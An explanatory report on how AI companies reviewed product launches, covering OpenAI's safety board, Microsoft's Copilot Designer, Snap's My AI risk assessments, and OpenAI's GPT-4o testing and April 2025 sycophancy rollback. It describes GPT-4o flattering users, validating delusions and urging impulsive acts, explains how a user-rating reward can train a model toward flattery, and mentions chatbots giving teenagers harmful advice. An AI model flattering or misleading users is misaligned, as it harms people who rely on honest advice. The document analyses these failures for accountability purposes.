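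It is unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the review at all. Mowshowitz, who thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, still wrote that the decision not to send it to the safety board "was not crazy". The board had already reviewed GPT-4, and the companies had tied its reviews to a model's capabilities, so a cheaper version with similar abilities might reasonably not need another one. But someone had to decide whether the new version was similar enough, and according to Murati, Altman attributed that decision to lawyers who had not made it. A less careful executive might have accepted his word, and the model could then have skipped the review without anyone taking responsibility for an exception.

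In court, Molo asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman paused and said, "I think so." Asked whether he had misled or deceived the people he worked with, he avoided direct answers before saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to The Mendocino Voice. He did not explain in that exchange what he had told Murati about the legal department or what he had told the directors about the three enhancements.

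Musk sued over OpenAI's change from a charity into a for-profit business, as The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* explains. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict doesn't settle who told the truth about the safety board, because the jury did not have to decide which models the board had approved.

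OpenAI has since described other bodies that oversee its releases. According to OpenAI (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. A committee of directors, formed in May 2024, oversees major model releases. The committee gives directors a formal role in launches, which they lacked when they learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

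### Microsoft's sensitive uses review and Copilot Designer

Microsoft's "sensitive uses" review examines a single high-stakes use of AI, regardless of who made the model. It is separate from the joint board, which reviews powerful models before release regardless of how they might be used. The team responsible reports the case to the Office of Responsible AI, which examines it and tells the team what safeguards are needed. A Responsible AI Council, led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, handles the hardest questions. Microsoft publishes counts of sensitive uses reviews but seldom describes an objection in enough detail for outsiders to follow it.

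Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineering manager, made one such objection public himself. It concerned Copilot Designer, an image generator rather than a chatbot, which Microsoft had built on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. Jones did not work on the product but tested it in his own time in late 2023. He found that harmless-looking prompts could produce violent and sexualised pictures of women, and that the tool would draw teenagers with assault rifles or using drugs.

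Jones reported this inside Microsoft in December 2023 and asked the company to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. Microsoft acknowledged his concerns but kept the tool available and referred him to OpenAI. When OpenAI didn't answer, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking its directors to take DALL-E 3 down. Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the post, and he did. In January 2024, he wrote to members of Congress.

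On 6 March 2024 he sent letters to Lina Khan, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, and to Microsoft's board. He wrote that over the previous three months he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the tool. He had also proposed smaller steps, such as adding a warning and changing the age rating, which listed the app as suitable for everyone. Microsoft told CNBC, which reported the letters, that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had set up internal channels for raising them.

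Two days later CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts Jones had complained about, including "pro choice", which had produced violent images about abortion. The tool now also refused to draw children with assault rifles and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. Other prompts still worked. A request for a car accident, for example, could produce bloody pictures of women.

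Microsoft overruled Jones's request to withdraw the tool, then partly reversed its position by blocking some of the images. It said it adjusted its filters continuously, so it may already have planned some of these changes. But Jones had complained internally for three months with little visible effect, and the new blocks appeared within days of his letter to the regulator and the news coverage. The publicity probably contributed more to the changes than his internal reports did.

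## Snap: the risk assessment for My AI

Outsiders know about the launch reviews of Bard and Bing mostly from what people said about them afterwards. For My AI, the chatbot that Snap added to Snapchat in 2023, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), obtained all five versions of the risk assessment. In the first four, Snap rated the remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17 as high and marked it "accepted". When the ICO threatened to act, Snap said it had filled in the form wrongly. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (21 May 2024) explains why the Commissioner believed Snap.

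### From idea to launch in under two months

My AI runs on OpenAI's GPT models. When a user writes to it, Snap sends OpenAI the message along with the user's earlier messages, whether the user is under 18, the user's city if they share their location, and Snap's rules for the chatbot. Snap checks the reply against a list of terms before showing it. Snap later added adverts from Microsoft, which receives messages that suggest the user wants to buy something.

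Snap first considered a generative AI feature in January 2023. It dated its first data protection impact assessment (DPIA) Friday 24 February and released My AI to subscribers of Snapchat+, its paid service, the following Monday. Snap sometimes tests new features on these subscribers because they are its most engaged users. Users aged 13 to 17 make up about 14.5 percent of Snapchat's daily users in the UK, but they made up 25.5 percent of daily Snapchat+ users in March 2023 and 35.5 percent of the people who used My AI each day before its general release. A limited release can keep a new product away from vulnerable users until the firm has fixed its worst faults, but children made up a much larger share of users in Snap's limited release than in the full one.

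Snap dated the second DPIA 13 April and opened My AI to all UK users on 19 April. In March it had asked the ICO for a meeting, with My AI on the draft agenda, but they did not meet until 20 April, the day after the general release. When the ICO later asked to see the DPIA, Snap replied that the assessment was a "live document" and that the company was "not minded to share it at this stage". On 19 May the ICO used its legal powers to demand every version.

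The third version of the risk assessment has the same date as that demand. The fourth is dated 26 May, the day Snap handed it over. Snap then supplied the three earlier versions with parts blacked out, and produced full copies on 5 June after the ICO insisted. The ICO opened an investigation that month.

On 6 October the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice, warning that it intended to order Snap to stop using UK users' data for My AI until Snap produced a DPIA that the ICO confirmed as compliant. Snap sent a fifth DPIA on 22 November and argued its case at a hearing in December. The ICO did not issue the order.

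### What a DPIA must contain

Under Article 35 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, a DPIA must contain four things:

- a systematic description of what the firm plans to do with the data, and why
- an assessment of whether this is necessary and proportionate to the purpose
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
- the measures the firm plans to take against those risks.

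The ICO reads "rights and freedoms" to mean people's rights in general, not only privacy. A DPIA for a chatbot should therefore also cover harmful advice and emotional dependence, which makes it closer to a general safety review than its name suggests.

Article 36 requires a firm to consult the regulator if its DPIA indicates that the risk would be high "in the absence of measures" by the firm to reduce it. The Commissioner applied this test to the risk that remained after safeguards, although the words, read literally, could cover any risk that is high before them. Snap's fifth DPIA rated some risks high before safeguards but none high after them, so he found that Snap had no duty to consult.

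The duty to consult therefore depends on the firm's own risk rating. A firm that rates the risk as medium can launch the same day, but one that rates it as high must consult the regulator and wait up to eight weeks for written advice, or up to 14 in complex cases. If Snap had consulted the ICO on the date of its first DPIA, an eight-week wait would have delayed the subscriber release from 27 February to late April.

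### The entry for 13- to 17-year-olds

In each of the first four versions, Snap listed the risks to users in general and said they would be "compounded" for teenagers. It rated the added risk in single words, without giving reasons. In the fifth version, it split the risks to teenagers into separate entries. Three of these appear below with the original entry.

| Version of the DPIA | Risk to users aged 13 to 17 | Likelihood | Severity | Overall risk | Residual risk |
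|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to fourth | General risks, "compounded" for teenagers | Probable | Significant | High | High, "accepted" |
| Fifth | Unsuitable content, including adverts | Probable | Significant | High | Medium |
| Fifth | Not understanding how My AI uses their data | Probable | Significant | High | Low |
| Fifth | Unsafe profiling, such as micro-targeted adverts | Remote | Significant | Medium | Low |

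On its face, the first row is a risk acceptance, in which Snap launched My AI knowing that a high risk to teenagers remained. Given that risk, it should have consulted the ICO before launching, but it didn't.

Snap said the word "high" was a mistake. In a signed witness statement to the ICO, formally declared to be true, a senior executive said Snap had concluded at meetings from 22 to 24 February 2023 that its safeguards had dealt with all the high risks, and that the remaining risk to children was medium. Someone then recorded this wrongly in the first DPIA, and staff copied the mistake into the next three "without anyone in the team noticing".

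The Commissioner was not wholly comfortable with this, noting "some inconsistency" in what Snap had told him about its DPIA process and the wrong rating. Snap had called the process "careful, thorough and rigorous", yet an error this important had apparently gone through it four times. He still accepted that Snap had actually judged the risk to be medium. He relied on Snap's representations and the executive's statement for what happened at the meetings, and cited no minutes.

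There are good reasons to believe Snap. It said its detailed risk assessments were in other internal documents, which it called "Quips", so the DPIA may have been little more than a summary. A company that knew the law and thought the risk was high would also have been foolish to write that down and then skip the consultation. Ruth Boardman, a data protection lawyer, writes in *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs* that errors and one-word entries are hard to avoid when an organisation completes these forms at scale. She suggests an automatic check on any form that shows a high residual risk.

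But the rest of the form does not fit Snap's explanation well. The first two DPIAs contained no safeguards specifically for teenagers, so it is hard to see what had lowered the extra risk to them to medium by 24 February. Snap's staff also marked the risk as "accepted". Snap's labels match those in the ICO's sample DPIA form, on which the assessor marks each risk as eliminated, reduced or accepted. If safeguards had cut the risk from high to medium, staff would normally have entered "reduced", so they probably got two boxes wrong.

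Snap's account is believable, but the DPIA still looks like a weak safeguard. If "high" was the true rating, Snap released the chatbot to teenagers knowing the risk was high, and broke the law by not consulting the ICO. If it was a mistake, the people who approved the launch either didn't read the entry about children or saw it and did nothing. Staff then missed the mistake in three more versions, two of them dated after the ICO had asked to see the document. In both cases, the DPIA should have halted the launch but had no effect on Snap's decision.

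A reviewer could have given a high rating as a way of objecting, but there is no documented evidence of that. Nobody at Snap has said they meant it that way, and the Commissioner mentions no employee who opposed the release. Snap gave him a list of the senior executives and teams involved in the decision to introduce My AI, but the ICO did not publish their names.

### The fifth version

Snap wrote a much fuller assessment once it faced an order to stop. The Commissioner had provisionally found that the earlier versions did not properly explain how Snap used conversations for advertising or how long it kept the data. In the fifth version, Snap set out step by step what it sent to OpenAI and Microsoft, and gave a retention period for each kind of data. It kept most conversations until the user deleted them or closed the account. Snap also replaced a vague reference to the number of users with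 daily and monthly figures for the UK, the EU and the world.

The Commissioner called the earlier risk assessments "cursory". In the fifth version, Snap described seven general risks, including that teenagers might rely on My AI for emotional support and become isolated. It explained each rating and listed the safeguards it had considered and rejected. It then reassessed the risks to teenagers under each of the 15 principles in the ICO's code on designing online services for children.

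Snap also identified safeguards for teenagers. It used the lower of a user's stated and estimated age to tell My AI when to give age-appropriate answers, let parents see whether their child was using My AI, and tried to stop the chatbot from writing school essays.

The investigation also changed the product slightly. In the first three DPIAs, Snap had relied on a notice telling new users not to share confidential or sensitive information with My AI. It then removed this instruction from the notice and left it on a support page, although users were sharing such information, and no DPIA explained why. In December 2023, two months after the preliminary notice, Snap showed users a revised warning. By February 2024, parents could switch off My AI on a teenager's account.

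The added detail in the fifth DPIA did not always improve its reasoning. Snap concluded that people would, if anything, be "more tentative" about sharing personal information with My AI than with older online services. Yet in an internal update from April 2023, it had described the chatbot as an "AI best friend", and people usually tell a best friend more than they tell a search engine. Snap also rated the risk from sensitive data, such as information about health or sexuality, as "probable" and "significant" but called the overall risk medium, although it had given teenagers an overall rating of "high" based on the same two words. By "probable", it may have meant only that people would probably share such data, not that harm was probable. The Commissioner didn't remark on the difference between the overall ratings.

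### What the Commissioner left open

The Commissioner decided that Snap had a compliant DPIA as of 22 November 2023 and had not broken the duty to consult. He had provisionally found that Snap lacked a compliant DPIA when it launched My AI, but he neither confirmed nor withdrew that finding. He said only that there were no longer grounds for an enforcement notice, because the new DPIA already met the requirements the notice would have imposed. The ICO announced no penalties for past conduct, such as fines or reprimands, which Boardman points out are a separate matter.

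He also made no finding on whether Snap had a lawful basis for using the data, whether it kept conversations too long or whether it was right to expect users to be cautious. Snap had to show that it had considered these questions, but its answers did not have to be right. The High Court has held that a DPIA still fails if the firm starts from something "demonstrably false" or if its work is "clearly lacking". But a firm can meet the requirement with a thorough assessment of a chatbot that still gives teenagers bad advice.

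Stephen Almond, the ICO executive who signed the decision, called the investigation "a warning shot for industry" in the ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024). Other firms could reasonably draw a milder lesson, since Snap launched with a poor DPIA, improved it nine months later when a regulator threatened to act, and kept My AI running throughout. The Irish regulator had more effect on Bard's launch because it intervened before release.

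### The American cases

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looked into My AI while checking whether Snap was obeying a 2014 settlement. On 16 January 2025 it referred a complaint to the Justice Department about the chatbot's alleged risks and harms to young users. The agency said in its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) that it had "reason to believe" Snap was breaking the law or was about to. The FTC must refer a case to the department if it wants civil penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025).

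The three Democratic commissioners voted for the referral. Andrew Ferguson (2025) objected in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the complaint misread the law and conflicted with the constitutional right to free speech. President Trump made Ferguson the agency's chairman a few days later. As of late 2026, there is no public sign that the Justice Department has filed the complaint. Its text remains secret, so the referral shows only that three commissioners thought the evidence justified a case.

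Utah's lawsuit has revealed much more about what Snap's staff thought. The state sued on 30 June 2025, accusing Snap of harmful design, deception and breaches of Utah's privacy law. It blacked out most of what it said about internal concerns in the first public version, the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025), but Snap agreed in July to make nearly all of it public. The Salt Lake Tribune's *How Snapchat gets Utah kids hooked* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, Snap tested My AI "for an unusually short time" and some senior engineering managers called the decision to launch it quickly "reckless". Katie McKellar's *Redacted details in Utah's Snapchat lawsuit are now public* reports that employees also warned that the chatbot "can be tricked into saying just about anything".

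These remarks are the closest thing to a documented objection in the My AI case. Utah says employees voiced concerns about Snap's ability to manage the technology responsibly before the press reported on the chatbot's faults. The Washington Post reported on 14 March 2023 that My AI had told an account registered to a 15-year-old how to hide alcohol and drugs from a parent. If Utah is right, employees spoke up at least five weeks before the general release, and Snap overruled them by going ahead.

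That code is provisional because the public has only fragments that Utah's lawyers chose, without names or dates. The managers may have said "reckless" after the launch, or only to each other and not to anyone who could have delayed the release. In the reply that McKellar reported, Snap did not address the managers' words but said it had added safety and privacy protections to My AI since April 2023 and continued to monitor it.

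Utah's complaint dates the introduction of My AI to May 2023, although subscribers had it in February and Snap dates the launch to April. The complaint also alleges that Snap wasn't monitoring My AI conversations for breaches of its rules, but the ICO obtained a daily log of problems with the chatbot's replies that Snap kept from April to June 2023. The allegation could still be true if staff recorded the faults they heard about without checking conversations systematically.

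Snap tried to stop Utah in federal court. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed eleven days before the state sued, challenged Utah's use of consumer protection law to regulate how Snapchat deals with minors. Judge Jill Parrish dismissed the case on 24 March 2026 because she did not want to interfere with the state proceedings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026). MLex's *US judge dismisses Snap lawsuit against Utah over child safety enforcement* (2026) reports that she also found Utah had not sued in bad faith. She did not decide whether the allegations about My AI were true, and the ruling left Utah free to pursue them in state court.

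West Virginia brought a similar case on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026), the state alleges that Snap tested My AI only briefly and released it first to paying subscribers, thousands of them teenagers, to "test new features at scale". No court has ruled on the claim, but the part about teenagers is plausible because more than a third of My AI's daily users in the UK were under 18 during the subscriber release.

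## OpenAI: the GPT-4o launch and the flattering update

Snap's risk assessment became public because a regulator demanded it, whereas OpenAI voluntarily published much of the evidence about its own best-known failed launch. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then explained which checks had missed the problem and which staff concerns it had set aside. It had first released GPT-4o in May 2024, after a week of safety testing that employees had complained about.

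### The week of testing in May 2024

GPT-4o, which handles text, images and audio, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, such as by teaching someone to build a biological weapon. Three anonymous sources told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week. The Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and one of the three sources complained that the company "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

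OpenAI disputed part of this. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A representative of the preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing was "squeezed". His team had done dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities. In April he had also agreed with Mira Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

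The fallback plan was sensible because it would have let OpenAI act on a bad result without missing its launch date. The tests could also block a release, at least on paper. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), published almost three months after the launch, says the company may deploy only models that score "medium" or below after safeguards. But the preparedness team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. If the team missed a danger for lack of time, neither the deployment rule nor the fallback plan would protect users.

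The employees expected GPT-4o to pass its tests, and none of those the Post quoted said the tests had missed a catastrophic risk. They objected to the schedule, and OpenAI overruled them by keeping to it. Held said the company would allow more time in future.

### How lawsuits use the week of testing

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* relies heavily on the Post's reporting to argue that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market, but several of its claims go beyond that reporting.

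The Post reported that the tests took one week. The family's lawyers, citing "reports", allege that OpenAI squeezed "months of planned safety evaluation" into that week, but the Post's article mentions no such plan. One of the lawyers, Jay Edelson, made the same claim to TIME and said that OpenAI wanted to beat Google's Gemini. The lawsuit also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming. The Post reported that employees complained and that the company's leaders set the launch date, but it did not say who rejected the complaints.

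The lawyers also say the launch "triggered an immediate exodus" of safety researchers, and name Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who resigned the next day. But according to the Post, Sutskever had been absent from the company since Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023, so his resignation is poor evidence of how staff reacted to the testing. The lawyers' other additions are so far only allegations, though the lawyers may have evidence they have not yet made public.

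More importantly, the rushed tests had little to do with how ChatGPT talks to a suicidal teenager. They fell under the Preparedness Framework, which covers disasters that could kill or severely harm many people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Several more weeks of those tests would probably not have revealed the behaviour the Raines complain about. OpenAI tests answers to questions about suicide separately, but the Post did not report whether it had rushed those tests too.

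The complaint's better evidence about the review comes from OpenAI's own report on GPT-5, a later model. When testers asked GPT-4o a single harmful question, it scored 100 percent in the category for self-harm instructions. In conversations of several turns, its score fell to 73.5 percent. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single questions. The figures don't prove that, because OpenAI published them in August 2025, after the launch, but they show how much a single-question test can miss. OpenAI had reason to know this before GPT-4o came out, because most of the problems with Bing's chatbot 15 months earlier had occurred in long conversations.

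The family also objects to new behaviour guidelines that OpenAI issued five days before the launch. Under the earlier guidelines, the chatbot was supposed to refuse requests for self-harm content. In the new ones, OpenAI told it to give distressed users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". The lawyers quote those words in the complaint's introduction, which is misleading on its own because they mention only much later that OpenAI also told the chatbot to encourage users to seek support and to give them crisis resources. Their criticism may still be right, since a chatbot that must never leave a conversation can do harm even if it also recommends a hotline.

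In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The Decoder reported that OpenAI also argued he had broken the terms of use and worked around the safety filters. In a public statement the same day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the original complaint had quoted his chats selectively. The statement did not discuss the testing of GPT-4o.

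A San Francisco judge granted a petition in February 2026 to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits in California state court, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among them. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). There is no public sign of a trial date. In a separate federal case over two deaths, a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause the suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

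Later plaintiffs have repeated the claims about the launch. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, again alleges that OpenAI compressed months of testing into a week and that Altman overruled the safety team, and it quotes the remark about the party. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, accusing it among other things of testing too little for safety between releases. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the eight suits share the same lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had sued in June, and Texas sued in October over harmful advice and addictive design, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The repetition of the one-week claim in so many filings does not show that many witnesses support it. The party quotation, at least, comes from one anonymous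 person who spoke to the Post in 2024.

### How ratings can reward flattery

Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update, so that version of GPT-4o played no part in his death. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year, each combining many small changes that engineers had tested separately. For the April version, they added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

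The reward affects the model during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes replies to a prompt and a scoring system rates them. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In a simplified version with two signals, the score is

R = (1 − w) × P + w × U

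where P is the primary signal for quality, U is the predicted user rating and w is the weight on that rating.

Suppose someone shows the chatbot a weak business plan. A frank reply gets 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for the user's rating, while a flattering reply gets 0.5 and 0.9. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its real weights. If the user's rating has a weight, w, of 0.2 and quality has the remaining 0.8, the frank reply scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.58, so the model learns to be frank. If engineers raise w to 0.5, the scores become 0.60 and 0.70, and it learns to flatter. The order switches when w passes 0.375. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the frank reply still scores higher on quality, but quality no longer has enough weight to decide the outcome.

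A rating also comes too early to measure much of what matters. The user can say at once whether praise for the plan felt good, but won't learn for months whether the business failed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to The Decoder, OpenAI had also trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between two replies. Such choices can favour flattery for the same reason.

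The ratings were probably the main cause but not the only one. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the chatbot too flattering when combined. In some cases the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, said the update's system message, a set of standing instructions to the model, had "unintended behavior effects". All these explanations point to the same weakness in the review. Engineers who test each change separately can miss their combined effects.

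### The checks on the April 2025 update

Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one of these, which staff called HH, stood out in the A/B test. The two reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. The table combines their account with OpenAI's post-mortem.

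| Check | What it covered | Could it block the release? | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | OpenAI describes no blocking limit | Generally good |
| Expert "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it | No, the testers were advisory reviewers | Slightly "off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Yes, although OpenAI used tests of invented facts and deception mostly to track progress | Among the highest scores of the candidates |
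| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming | Severe risks from the most advanced models, and risky new products | Yes, where they applied | OpenAI does not say whether it ran them |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences between replies, and usage | OpenAI describes no blocking limit | Users liked HH and came back to it more often |

The tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether someone with bad intentions could get the model to do something harmful. They were poorly suited to catching flattery, which can harm an ordinary user who wants honest advice. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, even though the company had already discouraged the behavior in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

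OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems. In autumn 2024, they and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use a chatbot more. But it gave OpenAI good reason to be wary of treating more frequent use as a sign of success. OpenAI admits that its work on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process.

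The A/B test was also less independent than it looked, because it judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which engineers had just trained the model to improve. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not whether the ratings were a sensible training target. The vibe check was the only check designed to catch problems that the automated tests and the A/B test might miss, and it could not block the release.

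OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The post-mortem identifies the decision-maker only as "we". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but they don't say who gave the final approval.

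OpenAI had reasonable grounds for releasing the update. Testers can dislike a new tone as a matter of taste, and a company that stopped every update its staff found a little odd would release very few. The model had done well on the formal tests, and the trial users were real people using it for their own purposes. But OpenAI could have extended the trial or asked the testers to find examples of what bothered them. Either would have taken only some time, and nobody has mentioned a deadline that would have made this difficult.

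### Release and rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update between Thursday 24 April and Friday. Altman announced that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained almost immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. More seriously, OpenAI found that the model could validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

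By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. When the rollback began, the update had been fully available for about three days on a service with 500 million weekly users.

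The rollback also undid less than OpenAI's first statement implied. The company told users they now had an earlier version with "more balanced" behaviour. That version, which staff called GG, dated from late March. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG rather than restore an older version because GG had improved at maths, science and coding. HH therefore counts as *reversed after launch*, but a milder form of the fault stayed in ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced that model in August.

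OpenAI had some warning about that earlier version too. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person had. Altman asked a few deputies to look into them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails put the new behaviour "on our radar". It is not publicly known whether anyone passed the emails to the people reviewing HH a few weeks later.

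### What the testers flagged

OpenAI and its staff agree that the testers had doubts but describe those doubts differently. According to the post-mortem, sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement, "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, handled the vibe check. One member told the Times that the team had said HH felt off, which matches OpenAI's version almost word for word. The article is much more precise about the problem, describing a model that was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that Model Behavior created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

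What went wrong in the review depends on how specific the testers' objection was. If they could say only that the model felt odd, the decision owner had to weigh a vague impression against good numbers, and the obvious remedy is a better test. If they had identified flattery as the problem, OpenAI already knew about the fault it later had to fix, and a better test might not have been enough. The company would have needed to give the testers more power, or at least require the decision owner to answer them in writing.

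The Times does not say when staff opened the Slack channel, which would help settle whether its account conflicts with OpenAI's. The article mentions the channel before it describes the decision, which suggests that staff opened it before the release. If so, OpenAI's statement could be true only in a narrow sense, for example if the testers discussed sycophancy on Slack but left it out of their formal notes. If staff opened the channel after users began complaining, the two accounts don't conflict.

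Both sides had some reason to slant their accounts. A firm looks better if its staff missed a problem than if it ignored their warnings, and a team looks better if it saw the problem coming. OpenAI did volunteer in its post-mortem that it had gone ahead despite its testers' doubts, so its account is not entirely self-serving. It also conceded that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Someone at OpenAI had therefore probably identified the problem before 24 April. It is much less clear that anyone told the decision owner that HH was sycophantic and should not be released.

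The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises the Times article as saying that the team "warned against the release". That goes further than the original, in which the team criticises the model but does not ask anyone to stop it. The testers' doubts are still a documented objection, because OpenAI itself recorded them, and it overruled them before reversing the launch. Google overruled a clear recommendation to block Bard, but the evidence does not establish that OpenAI did the same here.

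### Blocking a launch without a number

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, including personality, deception and invented facts, as possible reasons to block a launch. Most importantly, it committed to blocking launches over problems it cannot yet measure well, on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even if an A/B test looks good. Under that rule, the testers' unease about HH could have stopped its launch without any test score to support it.

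OpenAI also said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process
- give more weight to spot checks in the final decision
- let volunteers try some versions in an "alpha" phase before launch
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

These changes are sensible, but OpenAI did not say in the post-mortem who would decide whether a tester's concern is serious enough to block an update. Without a numerical limit, someone has to make that judgement. If the decision owner makes it, the testers are still advisory reviewers, although their concerns will be harder to ignore. If the testers make it, they can veto any update whose tone they dislike.

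There is good evidence that OpenAI changed its models and some of its tests. By August 2025 it was testing for harmful replies in conversations of several turns. GPT-5, released that month, was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at a Stanford University lab compared the two models, and Nina Vasan, the lab's director, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

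OpenAI also released GPT-5 with a manner that some users found cold, which suggests that it had become less willing to choose a personality by popularity alone. But the promise applies specifically when users like a version and testers don't. The best evidence that OpenAI has kept it would be a system card, release note or employee's account of an update that the company held back because of its behaviour, despite good A/B results. Companies have little reason to announce updates they never released, so OpenAI could keep the promise several times without outsiders noticing, and they would probably learn of a breach only after another failure.

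### The "Code Orange" memo

In October 2025, two months after GPT-5 came out, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to the Times. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

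That month Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and customers gained a choice of personalities, including a friendly one. He also planned to allow erotic chat for adults, but OpenAI later postponed it. OpenAI had recently estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. Another 0.15 percent, about 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

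In April, OpenAI let good figures, including how often users came back, outweigh its testers' doubts, and a target for daily users gives the next decision owner a reason to do the same. The target does not mean that OpenAI weakened its launch review. Managers reportedly told Google's safety and ethics staff to stand aside in 2023, but the reported parts of the OpenAI memo contain no such instruction. OpenAI says that it wants "healthy engagement" and that people returning to ChatGPT show that it is useful. Many of them surely do find it useful.

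## Meta: AI companions and the rules for minors

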